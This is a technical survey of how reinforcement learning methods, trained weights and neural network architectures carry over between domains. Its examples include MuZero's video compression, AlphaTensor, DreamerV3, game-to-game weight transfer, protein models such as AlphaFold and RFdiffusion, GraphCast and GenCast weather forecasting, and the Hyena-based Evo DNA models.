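The solution was to train the program to improve on its own past results. For each video and target size, the system stores a running average of those results. A new encoding earns +1 if it beats the average and −1 if it falls short, with size taking priority over quality. For example, if the past average for a clip is a quality of 38.0 decibels within the size limit, an encoding at 38.2 decibels within the limit earns +1, while one at 39 decibels that exceeds the limit earns −1.

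On 3,062 test clips, the basic version needed 4.72 percent fewer bits than the standard encoder for the same quality, and a version with a slightly modified reward needed 6.28 percent fewer. The basic version exceeded the size limit in 20 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for the standard encoder. Mandhane and colleagues measured quality here by how closely the pixels matched the original, and the reward used the same measure. On VMAF, a measure meant to reflect how viewers perceive quality, the savings shrank to 0.53 and 1.88 percent, so much of the gain was specific to the measure used in training.

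For the transfer, the team also built a new representation network and added extra predictions about the encoding, which they found crucial for learning the dynamics. The finished system uses no search, because an encoder has to work quickly. It takes the network's first choice for each frame.

### Matrix multiplication and formal proof

DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, though it needs more additions. The saving compounds when his method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of large matrices.

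Finding such a scheme is equivalent to writing a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes the multiplication, as a sum of simple terms. A scheme with seven multiplications corresponds to a sum of seven terms. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these terms into a single-player game and trained an agent based on AlphaZero to play it. On each move, the player chooses a term and subtracts it from what is left of the array, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Each term corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. The terms can contain only numbers from a fixed finite set, so the number of possible moves is finite.

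Any completed game gives a correct algorithm, because the terms add up exactly to the original array. AlphaTensor found algorithms that improved on the best known ones for many matrix sizes. Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, since additions and moving data also take time.

AlphaTensor's weights are useful only for its own game, but the matrix multiplication algorithms it finds are general tools. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that neural networks are among the many systems that multiply matrices. An algorithm AlphaTensor finds could therefore speed up the training of any network, including a general-purpose one.

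DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, uses reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is the next step of the proof. Lean checks every step mechanically, so the program gets feedback on whether an attempt succeeded without a mathematician reading it. Because a step is a piece of text, there is no fixed list of possible steps as there is in chess, and a language model has to propose candidates.

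### DreamerV3: one configuration for 150 tasks

All these projects changed some settings for the new problem. The DreamerV3 project, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, was a stricter test of how general a training method can be. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran DreamerV3 with the same hyperparameters on over 150 tasks in eight domains. The tasks included Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and the control of simulated robots.

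DreamerV3 shares MuZero's central idea of a learned model but does not use tree search. It trains three networks together: a *world model* that predicts what will follow from each action, a *critic* that estimates future reward, and an *actor* that chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from short imagined sequences generated by the world model. Unlike MuZero's model, the world model is also trained to reconstruct what the agent sees, and DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on this part of the training.

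Reinforcement learning usually needs new settings for each domain because the size of the numbers changes. A reward of 1 may be a triumph in one task and trivial in another. DreamerV3 therefore trains its networks to predict compressed versions of large quantities, using the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It also divides the expected total reward by its typical range whenever that range is greater than 1. This allows the same setting for exploration to work for tasks with large and small scores.

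*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint) compares DreamerV3 with other methods. DreamerV3 did better overall than MuZero on Atari with the same 200 million frames per game, although MuZero stayed well ahead in some games, such as Alien (56,835 points to 10,977). DreamerV3 also beat PPO, a widely used general algorithm that the team ran with its own fixed settings, in every domain. On a set of 16 games with randomised levels, it only equalled the best specialised method. The search-based program EfficientZero kept the record in a test that allows two hours of play per Atari game, although the conditions make a direct comparison difficult.

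Some settings varied between domains. Hafner and colleagues used a network with 200 million weights except on the two sets of robot-control tasks, where they used one with 12 million because it reached the same performance faster. They also varied the amount of training per step of experience by a factor of 32, to suit the number of steps each test allowed. These choices mostly affect the amount of computation needed, so they don't seriously weaken the result.

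The hardest task was finding a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a player to first collect and make eleven other items, such as a furnace and an iron pickaxe, in a world that is different every time. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this without human examples or a staged curriculum. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, each of which took about nine days on a single GPU. But at the end of training, it obtained diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which adds a transformer to the system, suggests that the original's memory may be too short for such long tasks.

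The team also adapted the game. They made blocks easier to break, gave the agent a reward of 1 for each of the twelve items, and let it choose from a flat list of actions, in which crafting a tool takes one command. The learning algorithm ran "out of the box", but people who knew Minecraft had prepared the environment.

*DreamerNav* later applied world models to robots moving through buildings, and the review *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* describes newer models that predict explicit three-dimensional scenes instead of hidden states. DreamerV3 learns new weights for each task, and Hafner and colleagues listed a single world model shared across domains as a goal for future research.

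### What the method still needs

In every case, the developers could define the possible actions, calculate a reward automatically and run a great many trials cheaply.

| Problem | Actions | Reward | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (MuZero) | Up to 18 joystick actions | Points | 20 billion frames per game |
| Video compression | 256 settings per frame | Better or worse than past record | Repeated encodings of 20,000 short videos |
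| Matrix multiplication | Terms from a finite set | Fewer terms | Arithmetic on a small array |
| Formal proof | Proof steps | A proof that Lean accepts | Runs of the checker |
| Minecraft (DreamerV3) | Flat list of commands | Twelve items | 100 million steps |

Learning a model relaxes the last condition but does not remove it. Twenty billion Atari frames are more than ten years of continuous play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a version of MuZero that learns more from games it has already played by repeating its search on them. It reached a median score of 731 percent with a hundredth of the frames, which is still over a month of play for each game. Even the video system had to encode each clip several times at each target size before its past results became a useful standard to beat, so the computation required grows with every video added to the training set.

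The reward is often the hardest of the three to supply. Game points and proofs come with a test of success, but the video team had to invent one, and its gains were smaller on a measure closer to what viewers see. For a task such as writing a fair employment contract, no program can calculate the score, and finding out how well a contract works may take years. Nothing in MuZero's equations is specific to games, but the method has no obvious starting point for a task like this.

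## What trained weights can do outside the domain they were trained on

AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 all started from random weights for each new game or task, so their results don't show whether weights from an earlier one would have helped. Other researchers have since transferred weights between board games and between problems in protein science, and have trained single networks on hundreds of tasks at once.

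### Why a Go network cannot read a chess board

A network of about AlphaZero's size might have a first layer, then 20 residual blocks with 256 channels each, then the output layers. A channel is a grid of numbers the size of the board. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers that adds its result to its input.

Each convolutional layer in this network combines a 3 × 3 patch from every incoming channel. A Go position is encoded in 17 input planes, so the first layer for Go has 3 × 3 × 17 × 256 = 39,168 weights. A chess position is encoded in 119 planes, so the first layer for chess has 274,176. The Go network therefore can't process a chess position, and trying to run one through it produces an error.

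Every layer inside the tower takes in and puts out 256 channels, whatever the game, so each has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. With two layers in each of 20 blocks, the total is about 23.6 million. This number doesn't depend on the size of the board, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every point. All 23.6 million weights would therefore fit into a chess network unchanged.

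The later layers of a Go network would not be much use in a new domain at first, because training adjusted them to work with the output of the network's original first layer, and a new first layer with random weights produces nothing similar. So the network is narrow partly because of its interface, meaning the shapes of its input and output, and partly because of its learned weights. An engineer can replace the interface, but would need to run experiments to find out how far the learned weights carry over.

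A network's input and output formats make transfer difficult even between similar games. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) points out that a network that chooses moves can transfer only if the two games have the same positions and moves, or if someone can map one game's positions and moves to the other's.

### Moving weights between board games

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, built such a mapping for Ludii, a software system that describes more than 500 board games in a common language. Their networks were almost entirely convolutional, so they could run on a board of any size. For each pair of games, their program matched input channels by meaning, such as the channels for the first player's stones in Gomoku (five in a row) and in Hex. If the pieces had different names, the program compared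 the written rules for each piece. It then copied the weights for matched channels and gave unmatched channels random starting weights, or zeros in the tests without further training.

Each network trained for 20 hours on one game, then played a second game against an opponent that had trained on the second game for 20 hours. The team measured the result before and after the transferred network also trained on the second game for 20 hours. A result of 50 percent means the network did as well as its opponent.

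| Trained on | Moved to | Wins with no further training | Wins after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 × 9 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 9 × 9 | 0.7% | 28% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

Misère Hex, the most informative case, reverses the goal of Hex, so a player who connects two sides of the board with a chain of stones loses instead of winning. The board, stones and possible moves are the same, so the interface fits perfectly, but the transferred network lost every game because it had learned to connect the sides. After 20 hours of further training it won 98 percent of games, so most of what it had learned was probably still useful. In both games, a network has to recognise which stones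 are about to connect.

Several of the high figures depend as much on the opponent as on the transferred weights. Games on small boards are shorter and need less computation, so a network gets through more training on them in 20 hours. This helps explain why networks moved from small boards to large ones often won, while those moved the other way usually lost.

The result for Minishogi, a small version of shogi, needs similar caution. A network with weights from Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one type of piece, also won 53 percent of shogi games without any shogi training, so the shogi opponent must have been weak after its 20 hours of training. The Minishogi network's score fell from 97 to 87 percent after further training, and was 65 percent in a version of the test where both networks had layers of equal width.

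The comparison after further training also gives the transferred networks an advantage, because they trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents trained for 20. It shows that existing weights can be worth reusing, but not that training on another game first is a good use of computing time.

Soemers and colleagues found that most networks moved to a different game, rather than a variant of the same one, won almost no games without further training. In some cases the old weights did lasting harm, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections, and the network trained on it at 13 × 13 won no games of ordinary Hex on the same board, even after 20 hours of further training. Networks that started from random weights did far better. The team suggested that the rules for connecting stones may differ too much, or that the value estimates may have been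 misleading, since draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

A later, larger set of experiments also had mixed results. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) summarised tests on 150 pairs of game variants, with transfer in both directions, and reported many successes and some negative transfer. They wrote one set of matching rules for all of Ludii, which by then held over 1,000 games, so they did not have to design a separate interface for each pair.

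### Reusing weights in protein science

Protein researchers routinely reuse weights. They usually start from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 or the University of Washington's RoseTTAFold, two programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins, was built from the trained weights of RoseTTAFold. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) trained those weights further on a different task. They added random noise to the positions of the parts in known protein structures and trained the network to recover the originals. The finished program can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new protein appears. For an equal length of training, starting from RoseTTAFold's weights worked far better than starting from random weights.

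AlphaMissense, from DeepMind, predicts whether a change to one amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. In *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*, Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023) made small changes to AlphaFold's architecture, trained the model to predict structures, and then continued training it on genetic variants. They used variants that are common in humans or other primates as examples of harmless changes, and variants absent from human populations as examples of harmful ones.

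BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2, without retraining it, to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) described it in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*. The program starts with a rough sequence for the new protein and uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how it would fit against the target. It then calculates how to change the sequence to improve the predicted fit, and repeats. This is gradient descent applied to the input sequence instead of the weights, which stay fixed. Laboratory tests confirmed that many of the designs bound to their targets.

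A set of weights trained only to predict protein shapes was therefore also useful for designing proteins and assessing mutations. These tasks all concern proteins, however. The inputs are still amino acids and their positions in space, and the physical regularities the network learned for one task hold for the others. This work gives no reason to expect the same weights to help with chess or English.

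### One set of weights for many tasks

Developers can also train one network on many tasks from the start. DeepMind trained Gato, an early large example, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion weights (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*).

Gato solved the interface problem by turning everything into one format. Text became a sequence of word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. Images became patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Button presses became whole numbers, and each force on a robot's joint went into one of 1,024 bins. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and like them it learned to predict the next item in the sequence, though the loss covered only text and actions. The team usually indicated the task by beginning the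 sequence with a recorded demonstration of it.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores zero. Most of its training data for games and simulated robots came from specialist programs that had learned by reinforcement learning. Its developers therefore built a broad system largely by training it on recordings of narrow systems' behaviour, without reusing those systems' weights.

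The range of tasks a network can do depends on its training data, even when its architecture is general. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used the architecture of Gemini, Google's family of general language models. They started from random weights and trained only on text records of four games: chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, which is chess with a shuffled starting position. Each training example began with commands that named the game and specified the output. The network had to give the position after a move, list legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. Existing game engines supplied the estimates it was trained to match.

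The resulting network has 2.7 billion weights and plays all four games. Combined with a tree search, it reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. It also tracked the position during the search, so it needed no separate program to apply the rules. Unlike Gemini, it is not a general assistant, presumably because its training text contained only games.

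A more recent paper, *Game-TARS* (2025), describes an agent trained on data from a wider range of video games with one common set of actions. The team tested it on browser games, the shooter Doom and 3D simulators that it had not trained on. It came close to human players or beat them in most of the browser games, but the team removed the time pressure by pausing these games while the model computed its next action.

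*GameSmith* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It trained one language model on three games from an earlier project and another on a large set of computer-generated games. Both models then played 54 game variants that neither had seen, against an ordinary language model. The model trained on the three games won 26.7 percent of its matches, and the one trained on the generated games won 39.7 percent. On grid games, they won 12.8 and 36.8 percent respectively.

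These scores were measured before any self-play, when the models had only learned from examples of play, so a better self-play algorithm cannot explain the gap. The two models ranked in the same order after self-play. The test may favour the generated games somewhat, since the 54 variants seem to belong to the same families.

*Stratagem* (2026) tested whether practice at games improves a language model's mathematics. Training on several games gave better results than training on one game in six of nine benchmarks. The largest reported gain was 6.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which is equivalent to solving two more of the year's 30 problems. The evidence for transfer from games to mathematics is thin, and the model had learned a great deal from text before it played any games.

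Even so, these projects suggest that the range of tasks a set of weights can handle depends largely on how varied the training data is. Gato and the board-game model both used existing architectures and objectives. A developer who has a narrow system, a suitable format and enough varied data can train a broader system without inventing a new method, though the data may be hard to get and the larger training run may be expensive.

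### When joint training makes a network worse

Training a network on several tasks together sometimes reduces its performance on each of them, which gives developers a reason to build specialised networks.

Fujita (2024) measured this on three board games in *AlphaViT*. He replaced AlphaZero's convolutional tower with a transformer, which can handle boards of different sizes, and added an input that identifies the game. He then trained a separate copy on each game and another on all three together. The table gives their Elo ratings and, for comparison, those of a standard AlphaZero program that he also trained.

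| | AlphaZero, one game | AlphaViT, one game | AlphaViT, three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 2,114 | 1,846 | 1,950 |
| Gomoku | 2,038 | 1,966 | 2,024 |
| Othello | 1,996 | 2,017 | 1,910 |

Joint training raised the Connect 4 rating by 104 points and lowered the Othello rating by 107. The difference in Gomoku was within the margin of error. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 107 points below an opponent scores about 35 percent, so the loss in Othello is noticeable but moderate. The outcome also depended on the network's design. A second version, of about the same size, lost 168 points in Gomoku and 228 in Othello when trained on all three games together.

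Gato also did worse than a specialist at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of them, whereas a model that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44.

One likely reason is that the tasks must share a limited number of weights. *RoboCat* (2023), which trained one network to control several kinds of robot arm, tested this. The main network could perform all of its training tasks, which came in 141 variations. The team also trained a much smaller version, with 364 million weights, on the same tasks and concluded from its results that a generalist needs enough capacity, at least for the harder simulated tasks. Reed and colleagues likewise suggested that a larger network might close the gap between Gato and the specialists that had supplied its data. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

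If limited capacity is the main problem, developers can reduce the problem by using more computation. The losses so far have also been in how well a network performs, not in how many things it can do. Fujita's jointly trained network was weaker at Othello than a specialist, but it could play two other games that the specialist could not. A developer may accept weaker play to get a system that can do many things, but has a reason to keep the system narrow if the goal is the best possible Othello player.

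A more serious limit appears in games that were missing from the training data. Fujita trained the networks in the table only on full-size boards and then tested them on smaller ones. On a 6 × 6 Othello board, the network trained only on 8 × 8 Othello had a rating of 1,819. The network trained on Othello, Connect 4 and Gomoku played full-size Othello well, but on the 6 × 6 board its rating was 1,090, lower than that of a simple tree search with no neural network (1,367). On a small Gomoku board, the two kinds of training gave almost equal results. A developer who wants a network to play on small boards should therefore include them in its training rather than rely on other games to make up for them.

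## Network architectures reused across the sciences

AlphaZero's convolutional layers came from image recognition, and Gato's transformer came from language modelling. DeepMind's protein and weather predictors and the largest DNA models also use computations that researchers first developed for other purposes, along with parts designed for the specific science. If such a system works only because of the specially designed parts, its architecture is of little use elsewhere. Removing or replacing those parts is therefore a good test of how general the borrowed core is.

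### Attention: from translation to AlphaFold 2

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages. Its main operation is *attention*, which combines information from all the items in a sequence. For each item i, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

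a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of each query. Suppose in the phrase "the river bank", the scores for "bank" are 0 with "the", 2 with "river" and 1 with itself. The weights are then about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The new representation of "bank" comes mostly from "river", which helps the network choose the right translation. The formula is not specific to words, so the items can be anything a developer can turn into lists of numbers.

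AlphaFold 2 applies attention to proteins. It takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, aligned in a table with one row per protein and one column per position. Positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein. Earlier programs used this clue with methods from computer vision. They treated the correlations between positions as an image and trained a network to turn it into an image of the distances between amino acids.

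*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose main part is the Evoformer. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates the table of sequences and a second table, the *pair representation*, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* explains that the Evoformer applies attention along rows and columns separately because both tables are two-dimensional.

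The most distinctive addition for proteins is the *triangle update*. The distances between three points have to be consistent: if amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair i and j by using the entries that link both of them to a third amino acid k. In simplified form, one of these updates is

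z_ij ← z_ij + Σ_k a_ik b_jk

where z_ij is the entry for the pair, and the network computes a and b from the other entries with learned weights. A second kind of triangle update uses attention, and adds a term for the third side of the triangle to each score. Neither update forces the entries to describe a possible shape. They make it easier for the network to learn which combinations are consistent.

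Jumper and colleagues tested the design with ablations, experiments that remove part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. The exact form of the triangle updates was not critical, since networks with only one of the two kinds still predicted structures very accurately, though networks with both did better. The other ablations showed that many mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

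Some of those mechanisms had little to do with proteins. *Recycling*, which is related to methods in computer vision, feeds the network's output back into the same network several times. It improved accuracy markedly. The team also hid parts of the aligned sequences and trained the network to fill them in, a method used earlier to train the language model BERT on text.

At CASP14, a blind test on newly solved structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The gap reflects the performance of the whole system, and it doesn't show how much the protein-specific parts contributed, because the entries differed in many other ways.

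### Graph networks: from simulated particles to weather

Unlike attention, which connects every item to every other, a graph network connects only the pairs that its designers choose. This restriction suits physical systems where most influence is local. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) describes a program that simulates materials as collections of particles. Each particle is a node, and edges join particles that interact.

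The program has three stages. An encoder turns the state of each particle into a list of numbers. A processor then runs several rounds of *message passing*. In each round, a small network computes a message for each edge from the two particles that the edge joins, and each particle's numbers change according to the sum of its messages. A decoder turns the result into physical quantities such as acceleration. All the particles share the same small networks, so the method can in principle learn any system that can be described as interacting particles.

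Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, used the same three stages to forecast the weather, and cited the success of earlier learned simulators as a reason to expect this approach to work. GraphCast takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead, up to ten days. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind speed at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe.

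The main change for weather was the graph. Weather data come on a grid of latitude and longitude, which distorts distances near the poles, as *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) points out. All 1,440 points in the top row of GraphCast's grid are the North Pole. GraphCast's encoder moves the data from the grid to a mesh that covers the globe evenly. Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four six times, which produced a mesh with 40,962 nodes.

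GraphCast's mesh also keeps the edges from all its coarser versions. On the finest mesh, neighbouring nodes are roughly 110 kilometres apart, so using only its edges, GraphCast's 16 rounds of message passing could carry information only about 1,800 kilometres. The longest edges, from the original icosahedron, carry it about 7,000 kilometres in one round.

To test these long edges, Lam and colleagues trained a version of GraphCast with the same nodes, encoder and decoder but only the 245,760 edges of the finest mesh, instead of all 327,660. The full version predicted every variable better, except in the stratosphere more than five days ahead. Without the long edges, GraphCast no longer beat the European weather centre's HRES forecast on geopotential, a measure closely related to air pressure, in the first five days. This is clearer evidence that a domain-specific part helps than AlphaFold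 2's victory at CASP14, because the two versions of GraphCast were otherwise nearly identical.

GraphCast beat HRES, then the most accurate conventional single forecast, on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time. Most of its failures were in the stratosphere. It also beat Pangu-Weather, a transformer, on 99 percent of the 252 measures that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported. GraphCast is a small network, with 36.7 million weights, and took about four weeks to train on 32 TPUs.

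One weakness of GraphCast is that it was trained to minimise squared error. When a storm could end up in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blur between them. Lam and colleagues tested whether this blurring explained GraphCast's lead by applying the best possible blur to both systems. GraphCast still did better on 88 percent of the measures.

### Diffusion: from images to molecules and weather

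Image generators had already dealt with a similar problem, since an average of many plausible pictures is a blur too. Many of them use *diffusion*, the same step-by-step removal of noise that RFdiffusion uses to design proteins. A simple version of the training loss is

l = ‖D(x + σε, σ) − x‖²

where x is a real example, ε is random noise, σ sets the strength of the noise, and D is the network that tries to recover x. Different starting noise leads to different results, each of which can be sharp.

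The network D has to return an array the same size as its input, and a suitable architecture for images already existed. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed U-Net in 2015 to segment biomedical images, for instance by marking which pixels in a microscope picture belong to a cell. One half of U-Net shrinks the image in stages to capture its overall layout. The other half enlarges it again, and direct connections between the halves restore the fine detail.

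U-Net was designed for a narrow scientific task, outlining cells, but later became the backbone of many image generators, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The architecture worked for both tasks, although weights trained to outline cells would have been useless for drawing a castle.

Researchers then applied diffusion in the sciences. AlphaFold 3 uses it to generate atom positions, with a method that Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) called relatively standard in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Here x is a list of atomic coordinates. At low noise, the network has to learn local details such as the lengths of chemical bonds, and at high noise it has to learn the overall shape. The denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for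 protein–aptamer complex prediction*. Ronneberger, by then at DeepMind, co-wrote both AlphaFold papers.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) applied diffusion to weather forecasting. The network starts from noise and the two previous states of the atmosphere, and generates x, the state 12 hours ahead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how GenCast feeds each result back in to generate the next step, until the forecast covers 15 days. Repeating the process with new noise gives an *ensemble*, a set of different possible forecasts from which forecasters can estimate probabilities.

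Price and colleagues reported that GenCast beat the European centre's ensemble, ENS, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 measures. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

Diffusion had a similar advantage for proteins and weather. Abramson and colleagues noted that each structure from AlphaFold 3 has sharply defined local details, even when the positions of the atoms are uncertain. The training objective used for images needed little change in either field, though the data and extra inputs were specific to each domain.

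### Whether physical symmetry has to be built in

A protein has the same shape whichever way it is turned. Designers can build this fact into a network by making it *equivariant*, so that rotating the input rotates the output by the same amount, whatever the weights are. The part of AlphaFold 2 that converts the pair representation into a three-dimensional structure works this way. It gives each amino acid its own frame of reference and calculates relative to those frames.

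AlphaFold 3 dropped both the frames and the equivariance. Its developers wanted to predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs, but the old frames applied only to amino acids, which made the system harder to extend.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main blocks | 48 Evoformer blocks | 48 simpler "pairformer" blocks |
| Table of related sequences | Updated throughout the main blocks | Four small blocks, then discarded |
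| Processing of pairs | Triangle updates | Largely unchanged |
| Output stage | Frames and side-chain angles | Diffusion on atomic coordinates |
| Rotation | Built into the output stage | Random rotations in training |
| Chemical plausibility | Penalties for impossible structures | Learned by removing noise |

Abramson and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because they had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's output stage reduced its accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained for complexes. In all but one category, it was also substantially more accurate than strong programs that specialise in a single kind of prediction.

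AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading protein predictor doesn't need built-in rotational symmetry. But it kept almost all of the pair processing, so its results don't show that such a predictor can do without domain-specific design altogether. It also changed many things at once, and its gains might have been larger with some form of symmetry.

The change also had drawbacks. Diffusion models can invent plausible detail, and AlphaFold 3 tended to produce compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because the older program predicts such regions as long loose loops. The simpler architecture therefore worked well partly because it was trained on the output of a model that still had the protein-specific parts.

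AlphaFold 3 also sometimes gets *chirality* wrong, producing the mirror image of part of a molecule. It did this in 4.4 percent of cases on a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, even though the team penalised such errors when ranking the predictions. AlphaFold 2 did not predict small molecules, so the two models can't be compared on this benchmark, and it isn't clear how many of the errors are due to the missing frames.

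A more controlled comparison favours built-in symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares equivariant and ordinary transformers trained to predict how rigid objects interact. The equivariant networks learned more from the same amount of data. Ordinary networks could close this gap if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples, much as AlphaFold 3 trained on rotated molecules. But when both types used the same amount of computation, the equivariant networks performed better at every budget the team tested.

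The two findings are compatible, because built-in symmetry can save computation without being necessary. A developer with plenty of computing power may prefer a plainer network that accepts more kinds of input. Brehmer and colleagues studied only one benchmark problem, so the saving may be larger or smaller for proteins.

### Long convolutions: from Hyena to Evo 2

Attention becomes expensive for long sequences because it computes a score for every pair of items. For a stretch of DNA a million letters long, that would be a trillion scores in each attention operation. Hyena, an architecture for language models, replaces attention with long convolutions. *EvoSNR-Prom* writes the operation as

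z¹_t = v_t

zⁿ⁺¹_t = xⁿ_t · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)_t, for n = 1 to N

y_t = zᴺ⁺¹_t

The network computes v and each xⁿ from the input sequence, and y is the output. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which adds up the current and earlier items after multiplying each by a weight from the filter h that depends on how far back the item is. For example, a filter of (1, 0.5) turns the sequence (2, 0, 4) into (2, 1, 4), because half of the first item carries over to the second position. Multiplying the result item by item by an x of (1, 0, 0.5) then gives (2, 0, 2). A filter by itself treats all items at the same distance alike, and this multiplication, called *gating*, makes the result depend on what the items are.

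The fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, computes long convolutions without going through every pair of items. For a million items, the work is proportional to about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that Hyena matched the quality of a GPT-style transformer on a large collection of text with 20 percent fewer floating-point operations (FLOP), which researchers use to measure the size of training runs. The runs were small, using up to 15 billion word pieces.

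*HyenaDNA* (2023) applied the architecture to the human genome, learning to predict the next letter of DNA as language models learn to predict the next piece of text. It handled up to a million letters at once, about 500 times more than earlier attention-based DNA models. According to *CodonMoE* (2025), HyenaDNA trained up to 160 times faster than transformers and led on more than 20 benchmarks. The review *Transformer models in genomics* is more cautious, describing it as competitive with two transformer models on several benchmarks despite having far fewer weights.

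The Evo models greatly scaled up this approach. They use StripedHyena, which puts some attention layers back among the Hyena layers. The first Evo has 7 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion letters of microbial DNA. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* gives the training time as two weeks on 64 GPUs, followed by two weeks on 128. Researchers use Evo much like a text language model. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, for example, they prompted it with part of a gene and had it write the rest.

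Evo 2 has up to 40 billion weights. It trained on about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 100,000 genomes across all domains of life, according to *From rules to foundation models*. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each letter, training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The DNA dialect* calls Evo 2 the largest pretrained DNA model, though it is less than half the size of the largest protein models and one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the latest language models.

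*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, the redesigned architecture that Evo 2 uses. The architecture combines convolutions of three lengths: short ones covering about 7 letters of DNA, medium ones covering about 128, and long ones covering the whole sequence. The short convolutions run especially fast on GPUs. The team compared several arrangements by training networks with 7 billion weights on 400 billion letters of DNA.

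| Repeating pattern of layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention, attention, attention | 3.09 |
| Long, long, long | 2.87 |
| Short, short, long | 2.88 |
| Short, medium, long | 2.83 |

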